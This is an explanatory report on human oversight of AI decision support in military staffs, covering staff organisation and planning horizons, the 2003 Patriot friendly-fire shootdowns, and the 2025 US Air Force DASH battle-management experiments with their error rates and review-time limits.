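# Human oversight of AI decision support in military staffs, from air defence to campaign planning

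## How a military staff divides work, time and authority

A military staff is the group of officers and specialists in a headquarters who help a commander run a force. They collect information about the enemy and their own units, work out what the force could do next, write the orders, and follow what happens once they go out. Most of this work involves documents, maps, spreadsheets and messages, and armed forces now use AI for a growing share of it. An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather, merge and present information or recommendations to a person who then decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, names the Maven Smart System as the best-known American example and points to others in Ukraine, Israel and China.

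Human oversight of an AI decision-support system means a person's real ability to understand, question, change or refuse what it proposes. An officer who has four seconds to approve a recommendation, and no other information to consult, can formally refuse it but exercises very little oversight. Whether an officer has that real ability depends heavily on the job. A check that works well for a group planning next spring's campaign could be useless to an air-defence crew, although both may get recommendations from a machine.

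Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics in the debate on military AI often object to "AI" in general when the objection holds for one type of system and fails for another. They ask writers to name the system and its use. A headquarters is a good place to follow that advice, because its members already sort their work by subject, by time and by who may decide.

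### The numbered sections

The sorting by subject is easiest to see in a joint task force, a headquarters that the US military sets up for a particular mission with people from more than one service. After the earthquake in Haiti on 12 January 2010, US Southern Command had one in being within two days, under its own deputy commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Task Force Headquarters* (2018), the doctrine manual for these headquarters, describes six main sections, each with a J for "joint" and a number:

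- J-1, personnel, works out how many people the force needs, with which skills, and keeps track of them.
- J-2, intelligence, describes the enemy and the surroundings, proposes objectives, and looks out for attempts at deception.
- J-3, operations, helps the commander direct what is going on now, usually from a joint operations centre.
- J-4, logistics, handles supply, maintenance, transport, engineering and health services, and advises on which proposed plans the force can actually support.
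- J-5, plans, leads the planning process and prepares the next phase of the operation.
- J-6, communications, provides the networks that everyone else depends on.

An army division uses G instead of J, and a brigade uses S, but the numbers mean much the same. A commander can add sections for training, finance or civil affairs. Some specialists have no section number, including the staff judge advocate, who is the headquarters' lawyer.

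The Joint Chiefs prefer this structure because it makes clear who is responsible for what, and because an officer arriving from another headquarters, or another country, knows at once where to go. They also admit that information tends to get stuck inside the sections. To deal with this, headquarters also form groups that draw members from several sections. The Joint Staff J7's *Joint Headquarters Organization, Staff Integration, and Battle Rhythm* (2019), a paper by Pentagon trainers who observe headquarters at work, explains the types. A planning team works on a single problem and disbands when it has finished. A working group gives advice on a lasting subject, such as targeting or the rules of engagement. A board gives guidance or makes a decision. A headquarters may list more than a hundred such groups and run 30 or 40 at a time.

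That arrangement takes many people, and some specialists are scarce. The J7 trainers warn that lawyers and political advisers often can't support several groups at once. They also saw working groups waste their meetings because members hadn't had time to read the material beforehand. So headquarters were already short of time for checking before they had language models.

A decision-support system that merges data from every section directly addresses the problem of information getting stuck within sections, which is a large part of its appeal. But it may be unclear which section vouches for the system's figures, a drawback that seems easy to overlook. A logistics officer answers for the logistics section's own forecast of how much ammunition a unit will have on Thursday, whereas software may build that forecast from logistics reports, intelligence on the roads and the operations section's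 list of planned fire missions.

### What the commander decides and what the staff prepares

Army doctrine calls planning "commander driven and staff supported". Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how the work is divided. The commander frames the problem, defines the end state, chooses the general approach and the decisive operation, and accepts risk. The staff maintain running estimates, compare options, synchronise the parts, and turn the commander's guidance into orders that units can carry out.

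The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which condenses the main US manual on joint planning, defines military risk as the estimated probability and consequence of the force failing to achieve its objectives while keeping itself adequately resourced. A staff officer can estimate both, and perhaps a program can too. Accepting the risk means taking responsibility for going ahead despite it. The commander of a joint task force answers to whoever set it up for everything the force does.

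Joint planning has seven steps, which show how the commander and staff work together. Once someone starts the planning, the staff analyse the mission and develop courses of action, which are possible ways to carry it out. They test each one in a wargame and compare the results. The commander approves one, perhaps with changes, and the staff write it up as a plan or an order. During this process, the planning team returns to the commander for guidance, usually at a board.

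Commanders delegate some decisions. Decision authority is the right of a named commander or delegate to make a given decision, and the duty to answer for it. The J7 trainers distinguish boards that the commander chairs from boards led by another senior leader, to whom the commander has delegated a particular matter such as allocating scarce equipment. A working group has no decision authority, even if its members are experts.

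Formally, the staff prepares and the commander decides, but the line between the two is less clear in practice. A commander who picks from three courses of action never sees the ones the staff has already rejected. If software drafts the mission analysis and omits a constraint or plays down a danger, the error carries through every later step, even though the commander still formally makes the decision. Assessing human oversight therefore requires knowing what information the commander had, as well as confirming that the commander made the decision.

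### Three time horizons

Joint doctrine splits planning by time as well. The Joint Chiefs give the following as one way for a headquarters to draw the lines, and add that the split varies with the situation and the level of command:

| Horizon | Usual span | Who does it | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current operations | Under 24 hours | Operations section, in the operations centre | Short orders that adjust what is already under way |
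| Future operations | 24 to 96 hours | A planning cell of the operations section | Branches: variations in case events take another turn |
| Future plans | Beyond 96 hours, to six months or more | Plans section and its joint planning group | Sequels: the operations that follow this one |

The hours are a convention, and the Joint Staff J7 trainers found that operations centres most often look 72 to 96 hours ahead, well past the manual's 24. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the Joint Chiefs place the future operations cell in the same centre. The hours may also have changed since 2018. The Lightning Press' *The Joint Forces Operations & Doctrine SMARTbook* records that the Pentagon reissued the manual under a new title in June 2022, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025) marks the current editions as open only to holders of a government access card.

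Planning teams also differ in how many people look at a product before it goes out, which matters for human oversight. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, teams working on current operations normally finish their planning without much contact with the rest of the staff. Future operations teams draw on the working groups and take their proposals to a board. Future plans teams usually bring in other headquarters and outside agencies too, and the manual allows for the extra time this takes. Fewer people therefore have a chance to catch a mistake in a machine-drafted order for tonight than in a plan for the spring.

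Even when the planning horizon is long, a staff can use only part of it. The brigade officers at the Modern War Institute describe the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters keeps a third of the available planning time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. A brigade that must act 72 hours after receiving its own orders has 24 hours to write orders for its battalions, including any time spent checking a machine's draft.

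Staffs carry out targeting at two speeds. Targeting begins with target nomination, which means proposing a person, place or object for attack, before the attack is approved. In deliberate targeting, staffs plan attacks on known targets through the regular planning cycle, which lasts 72 hours for US air operations. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become urgent, too late for that cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that only a small number of aircraft stand by for such targets, so a headquarters can't use the dynamic process for dozens of strikes just because the deliberate one is inconvenient. They also note that targets identified long in advance can suddenly become urgent. A fast decision can therefore rest on weeks of study or on almost none.

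### What the software does

Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed. This "OODA loop" has become the usual way to explain the purpose of decision support, and proponents usually promise that better software will let a force complete the loop faster.

Wood and colleagues date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them out of elaborate decision trees. They say the software helps most in the observing and orienting phases, where it sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture from scattered data. It can then help with deciding by generating and ranking courses of action. With machine learning, developers now train many of these systems on large amounts of data instead of writing the rules by hand. The patterns a model learns this way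 are much harder to inspect than written rules, which a doubtful officer could, at least in principle, ask to read.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco extend the list into the "act" phase. They find no single clear definition of an AI decision-support system in the literature and describe it as a system that performs six functions. The examples in the table are theirs, and the last column follows from what each function does.

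| Function | What the software does | Staff example | Where a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in and links data of many kinds, close to real time | Sensor reports, imagery, readiness data and social media posts go into one store | When choosing which sources to admit, and by sampling what comes in |
| Generate | Produces information or suggestions for a particular user | A logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition, with options for resupply | Before accepting, changing or rejecting an option |
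| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer arranges a screen around one assigned task | When deciding what the display will leave out |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | The Maven Smart System sends target data and fire orders to artillery units | Before the order goes out |
| Share | Passes some or all of the store to other authorised users | The software redacts information to suit a recipient's clearance | Before release |
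| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Updates reach a logistics system and set off replanning | At the receiving end, before anyone acts on the update |

"Generate" and "automate" are the obvious functions to check, since a person can read a suggestion before adopting it and approve an order before it leaves. In the Maven example, a human gives approval before the transfer to the guns. The other functions get less attention, but errors in them can do as much damage. No one can read everything that enters a data store in near real time, so the officer who uses the information depends on provenance, the record of which sources a statement rests on, how old they are and what was done to them. Without that record, a three-week-old report and this morning's satellite image can look the same on the screen.

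With the "interface" function, staff no longer copy figures by hand from one system to another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count this as a gain because copying is slow and produces errors. They are surely right, but copying also gave a person the chance to notice a mistake, such as a unit of 400 ordering rations for 40,000. A direct connection removes that chance, so someone has to decide whether to add a deliberate human check.

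### In the loop, on the loop, and two ways to go wrong

Writing about military AI often distinguishes a human *in* the loop, where the system waits until a person acts, from a human *on* the loop, where the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can step in. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s already had a mode that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. Switching it on left the operators on the loop.

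The phrases are useful for describing how a system works but are a poor guide to how good the oversight is. Someone in the loop with two seconds for each approval may have less control than someone on the loop with an hour to halt a delivery schedule.

People also misjudge machine output in fairly predictable ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have raised doubt. It includes missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Anchoring is the influence of a first proposal on all later thinking about a problem, and it can affect even a person who rejects the proposal. Suppose a program estimates that a convoy will need five hours. The transport officer distrusts the figure and raises it to six and a half, when a fresh look at the roads would have given nine. The officer's estimate is still too low because it started from the program's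 figure.

An earlier study by the Georgetown centre, summarised by CSET, lists automation bias with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and recency bias, the habit of giving the latest information too much weight. It also warns that large language models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations, because the models present errors confidently and can fabricate justifications for them. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly officers show these tendencies, but automation bias seems the greater worry when a person has seconds to answer yes or no, and anchoring when a staff spends days refining a machine's first draft.

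### Four questions for every case

Decision tempo is the time between when a decision is needed and the last moment it is useful. Review time is the time a person has to check one machine output before anyone acts on it. Review time cannot exceed the decision tempo, but it often depends more on the volume of output. Four officers who split 20 recommendations an hour between them have 12 minutes to review each one. If better software raises the number to 200 while the decision tempo stays the same, they have 72 seconds.

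The person who reads an AI system's output often lacks the authority to reject it. An analyst may spot an error but be unable to stop the process, while the commander, who can stop it, sees only a one-line summary. Oversight needs a way for the analyst to reach the commander in the time available.

Military actions and staff products differ in how easily they can be undone. No one can recall an artillery shell. A convoy on the wrong road can turn round, losing some hours and fuel, and a draft order is easy to change until the battalions receive it and begin their own planning. Many staff products are like the draft order in that they quickly become harder to change after a certain point, so a check is useful before then. When an act is irreversible and there is too little time to examine each output, people have to exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they decide whether to switch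 the system on at all. CSET gives similar advice, recommending that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system.

An officer can check a system's output more reliably against an independent source. Two screens that draw on the same data will agree even if the data is wrong. A telephone call to the depot can verify an ammunition count, and a driver who used the road yesterday can verify a route. Other outputs have no comparable check. The CSET study distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. It treats "What will the enemy do?" as a question whose uncertainty no system can remove. Extra review time helps less with an answer to that question, but the officer can usefully examine the assumptions behind it and the answers the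 system ranked lower.

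## Patriot air defence: decisions in seconds

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The Army fielded it in January 1984, and its software sorts targets by criteria that people wrote, a much older technology than today's machine-learning models. It is relevant here because two Patriot engagements in 2003 killed three allied airmen, and the inquiries recorded what the crews saw and how little time they had.

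### What the crew sees, and what the two modes do

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. The radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track", and the crew in the van see a symbol that shows how the computer has classified it. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and a higher Air Force authority gives permission to engage.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of a British board of inquiry, explains that the computer classifies a tracked object by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. One criterion is whether the object answers "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. In Iraq all coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was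 also an encrypted form, Mode 4. Failure to reply counts towards a hostile classification, even though the object may be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, so an operator who hesitates may let an enemy missile through. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so if the operator hesitates, the system launches a missile. The operator can still abort that missile in flight, but only if they notice the error within seconds.

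Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a track is easier to misread, and the Army's first guidance told units to leave the automatic mode off. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles, because intercepting one is too fast and too complicated for a person to direct step by step. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement already under way.

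### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight for them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing its pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the pilot as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and the navigator as Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

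The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide and very little information to check against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the air traffic. Both forms of IFF failed at the same time, for unrelated reasons. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show.

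Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The board thought the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. It also thought a crew with a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise that an aircraft without working IFF was friendly.

The sources give different figures for the time available. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but neither source explains how the time was measured. The difference matters because a minute is enough for a short radio call to someone with another radar picture, while ten seconds is not.

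*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board reached the same conclusion, which means the rules allowed the error.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Batteries kept the automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley gives the most detailed account of what followed on 2 April.

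Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who ran the engagement from the battalion, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready so that they would be prepared to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The missile was a PAC-3, Patriot's newer interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. With no ballistic missile to find, it locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, according to Hawley's reconstruction.

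The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on his way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. He had written about the marked air routes that kept pilots away from "the army's Patriot batteries", according to UPI (2003).

According to the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado made a deliberate decision to fire, based on a wrong identification. In the F/A-18's case, it is hard to find anyone who decided to shoot. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, that he did not hold the operators responsible either.

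Crews knew about false tracks. In recollections reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, described operators wondering whether a target was real or a false one generated by the computer. The Register (2004) quotes his account of a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, bursting in and shouting "Don't shoot!" At least some operators therefore doubted the system, but they had few ways to check a target in time.

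### Training, trust and the number of friendly aircraft

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people and watched crews train. They traced the shootdowns to choices that went back years.

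Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without testing whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the training courses covered little of this. Apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board criticised their training as rote drill. Hawley describes the result as automation bias, but does not put most of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them.

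This case study of two accidents was written by a man who had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had some stake in being right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reached much the same view. It found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The panel thought this suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for the Iraq war.

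The panel's figures help to show why. During the 30 days it examined, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amounted to about one in 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of the US batteries' 11 engagements. A system can be right about nearly everything in the sky and still be wrong worryingly often when it prompts a crew to fire. Operators who judge it by its long record without incident will trust its alarms too much.

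More training would help a crew understand this, but Hawley doubts it would be enough. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over at the right second. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

### Deciding before the alarm

Crews have only seconds to act once a track appears, so most of the judgement has to be made beforehand. Commanders do this through pre-delegation, deciding in advance when a crew or a machine may fire. They set these conditions through rules of engagement, operating modes, zones and routes for friendly aircraft, and crew training. Engineers also set some of them when they write the classification criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further, arguing that for weapons of this kind the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely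 fixed once a system is in service.

The Patriot units of 2003 had all of these arrangements in place:

| What people settled in advance | The choice they had made | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world | A descending Tornado fitted them |
| Rules of engagement | A battery could fire in self-defence without asking | The crew needed no second opinion |
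| Mode and launcher status | Automatic, with launchers on standby after the first shootdown | An order to get ready became an order to fire |
| Routes for friendly aircraft | Procedures written without regard to where the batteries were | The Tornado flew the published procedure and came within range |
| Crew training | Quick reactions to generic threats | The crew had little practice in spotting false alarms |

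The British board listed the items in the first two and last two rows among the factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss. So the events support the idea that the decisive judgements come early, but they also show its limit, because people had made those judgements badly or with a different war in mind. Pre-delegation moves the human decision to a calmer moment, when there is time to consult a lawyer, a pilot and a map, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will consult them.

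The last minute also mattered, because a working data link or a habit of waiting a little longer might well have saved the Tornado. The conditions for oversight were less fixed than Americans for Responsible Innovation suggest, because commanders changed the launcher status within days. That change made the second accident possible, which is a fair argument for working out these conditions before a war.

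After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley judged that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

### Would a slower system have let missiles through?

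Supporters of fast engagement can point to a good record against real missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who insist on approving every shot, and that too little trust in the machine is also dangerous. Failing to stop an attack can be deadly. In 2026 a drone evaded the defences in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, according to an Army investigation covered in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026), although this is a different failure from a crew deciding too slowly.

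The argument is strong for ballistic missiles but much weaker as a defence of the Tornado shootdown. Nine of the 11 American engagements were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so none was against a real anti-radiation missile. The British board wanted narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which would probably not have prevented any interceptions. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a critic named Coyle argued that "if they can't tell the difference between a missile and an airplane", they need much stricter rules of engagement.

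The F/A-18 is the harder case because its false track looked like the kind of threat Patriot was there to stop. Any delay to check such tracks would also have delayed the response to real missiles. Better radar data and a clearly worded order would have helped more than having the crew respond more slowly.

Rules set in advance can also prevent firing without causing delay. Patriot did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to a Central Command spokeswoman in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

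### What has changed since 2003

The senior RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4 IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control of the battery. Its members were puzzled that no one had fixed Mode 4 after it did badly in many exercises. They also heard briefings on Mode 5, a newer form then in development.

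In its first big revision, the Army added a coordination centre at battalion level because it believed two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. In a 2006 test of the new software, Hawley still saw friendly-fire incidents, and conditions likely to cause them, far too often. By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of engagement decisions and was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. The Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot. But training was not much longer, crews moved on before they became proficient, and errors like those of 2003 recurred whenever a test departed from its script.

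Recent friendly-fire cases involve other weapons, so they can't show whether Patriot has improved. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and all six crew members survived. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which include Patriot. However, Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* cites a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters could not verify, that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles.

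The case of the cruiser USS Gettysburg is better documented. In December 2024, it shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes the Navy's 152-page investigation, which found a rapid series of mistakes in the final minutes, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

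## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: battle management in minutes

An air battle manager, the officer who directs aircraft during a mission, usually has minutes to decide, whereas a Patriot crew had seconds. That should be enough time to read a recommendation and think about it. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments to test whether AI tools could speed up this work, and some of the tools produced more options than anyone could have read.

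### What a battle manager has to match

Air battle managers work in ground control centres or aboard the E-3 AWACS, a jet with a large rotating radar on its back. Paulson's *Air Battle Managers* lists "orienting shooters" and "pairing shooters" among their core functions, which means telling aircraft where the enemy is and deciding which aircraft takes which target. This work is part of current operations, and much of it responds to events the planners didn't expect.

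Suppose a missile launcher turns up on a road. The battle manager needs an aircraft that is close enough, has fuel, carries a suitable weapon and can leave its current task. That aircraft may also need support from a tanker and a jamming aircraft. The launcher could drive away at any time, and every aircraft in the air is burning fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command From the Air* describes a strike over Iraq in which an E-3 relayed an approved target to a nearby B-1B bomber, and the target was destroyed twelve minutes later. Several such problems can compete for the same aircraft, which helps explain why an officer quoted in Brown's *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo* ranks setting the right priorities above every other skill.

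### How the sprints worked

The Air Force called the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They took place in Las Vegas at an unclassified site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, the service's laboratory for command and control. Their designers used the Transformational Model, a breakdown of command and control that the Air Force developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model contains 52 kinds of decision, including 13 in battle management. Each sprint focused on one of those 13, and the output of each decision is used in the next.

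| Sprint | Decision under test | Who built the tools | Who used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions towards an object are possible, permissible and desirable, from attack to rescue or resupply | Four companies and a military team | US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which available weapon system best suits an identified target | Six companies and a military team | Air Force battle managers |
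| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which sequence of moves to make, with which supporting forces | Six companies and a military team | US, Canadian and British operators |

Each sprint lasted two weeks, during which the teams wrote much of their software. In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their ordinary tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports initial results in which average decision time fell seven-fold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

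Henley writes for the public affairs office of an Air Force wing, and most of the published figures on DASH come from public affairs releases or interviews with the officers in charge. The design of DASH 1 also slightly favoured the tools, because the crews always did the unaided run first and so had some practice by the time they got the software. Practice may explain part of the seven-fold gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

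### DASH 2 and the weapon that couldn't see through cloud

In DASH 2 the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working without them, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour. The department described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance.

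Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the sprints, was less enthusiastic. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he compared three human plans in about 16 minutes with ten machine plans in roughly eight seconds, but added that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. In his fullest example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for bad weather or for cloud, which can hide a target from the sensor. The rest of such a plan, including the range, fuel and warhead size, may be right, so a tired officer could easily approve it.

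Claude and the department may both be correct, since people make errors too and "on par" doesn't specify how high the shared rate was. The department says a single adjustment to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That would have cut the invalid share from 30% to under 10%, so one fault accounted for at least two-thirds of the tool's bad recommendations. Human crews are less likely to make the same mistake hundreds of times in an hour. A repeated fault is easier to repair once someone has found it, but until then it can affect every problem the tool handles.

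Claude expected later versions to do better. Two weeks, he said, had left no time to build in all the checks.

### DASH 3 and Ohlund's caveats

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that human teams in the third sprint typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97%. Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

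Col. John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the sprints, qualified the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The participants knew mainly about air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One task was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately put people under time pressure, which did not affect the software.

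The crews also lacked their usual networks and performance data, which are classified. They worked from unclassified approximations and a briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, they often forgot or misremembered this material. The software received the same package, but the company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its program could use. Ohlund also pointed out that the sprint tested one of the 13 steps needed for an executable plan, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

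These caveats make the 48% a poor estimate of how trained officers perform at their normal jobs. They weaken the case for the software less, because a large war would also bring unfamiliar problems and great stress. The most serious caveat seems to be the data preparation. In a real operation the weapons, fuel states and orders change by the hour, and someone would have to keep the cleaned-up data current. A mistake in that work would affect every option the tool produced.

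Breaking Defense contrasts DASH 3 with "other recent Air Force tests" in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. It doesn't name the tests, but the description fits DASH 2. The DASH 3 results don't establish that the developers had solved this problem by September, even though Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs). Henley reports that the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added it by hand as events such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could therefore score 97% without showing that it would reject an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

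### Three hundred options for each problem

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to check the solutions to one problem, and 100 hours to check everything the tool produced in an hour. A crew that took the 20 problems one after another within that hour would have three minutes per problem, or 0.6 seconds per solution.

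The difficulty remains even with an accurate tool. If a tool were as good as the DASH 3 winner, about nine of its 300 options would be bad. At 70% validity, 90 would be bad.

Ohlund reasonably defends generating so many options. As Henley quotes him, a bomber could approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and needs for refuelling or jamming. The software explores many such possibilities and commanders carry out only some, so alternatives remain if the situation changes. On this view, nobody was meant to read all 300 options. Many of them are probably close variants. But a person or a program still has to choose which few the battle manager sees.

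### Ranking, filters and sampling

The obvious way to shorten the list is to rank it, with the software scoring each option and the officer looking at the top three or so. The officer then depends on whatever the score rewards, such as speed, low risk or saving scarce missiles, and may not see that the fourth option was nearly as good and much safer. Ranking is also unlikely to catch the kind of error Claude described. A program that ignores cloud when it proposes weapons will probably ignore it when it scores them, so all three leading options could carry the same useless sensor. Options can also score highly only because the software has overestimated them, and the more options it scores, the more likely it is that one of these comes first.

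Filters apply fixed rules to every option, such as discarding any plan that breaks the rules of engagement or leaves an aircraft without enough fuel to get home. Unlike an officer, a filter can check all 6,000 options without getting tired. A simple rule about infrared weapons and cloud would have caught Claude's example, but somebody has to think of the rule first. When their data is out of date, filters can also remove good options without anyone noticing. If the database lists a repaired tanker as broken, the filter discards every plan that uses it, and the battle manager never sees those plans.

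Sampling means examining a few options at random to judge the whole batch. It works well for common faults. If one option in five has the same defect, a random sample of ten will include it about 89% of the time. If only one in a hundred has it, the chance is below 10%. The officer must also recognise the defect, which takes expertise when the error is subtle. And a clean sample is weak evidence that the plan a crew is about to fly is sound, so sampling is better suited to tests and exercises than to the last minutes before a strike.

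With all three methods, software or an earlier human choice does most of the sorting. Ohlund describes a similar shift in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. He says a human in the loop helps create the decision, while a human on the loop makes the final decisions from recommendations that the computer has already triaged, prioritised and sequenced. As the terms are usually used, both arrangements have a human in the loop, because the computer waits for approval. Ohlund's distinction is still useful because the officer in his second arrangement has much less influence over the plan they approve.

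The most practical check may be for the crew to examine in full only the plan it intends to use, and to compare it with at least one source that the software didn't use, such as a weather report from a pilot in the area. The eight seconds in DASH 2 covered only generating the options, so a crew could spend five minutes reviewing its preferred plan and still finish well within the 16 minutes that people needed unaided. The crew wouldn't learn in that time whether a better plan was lower down the list, but it should be able to notice a problem such as cloud cover.

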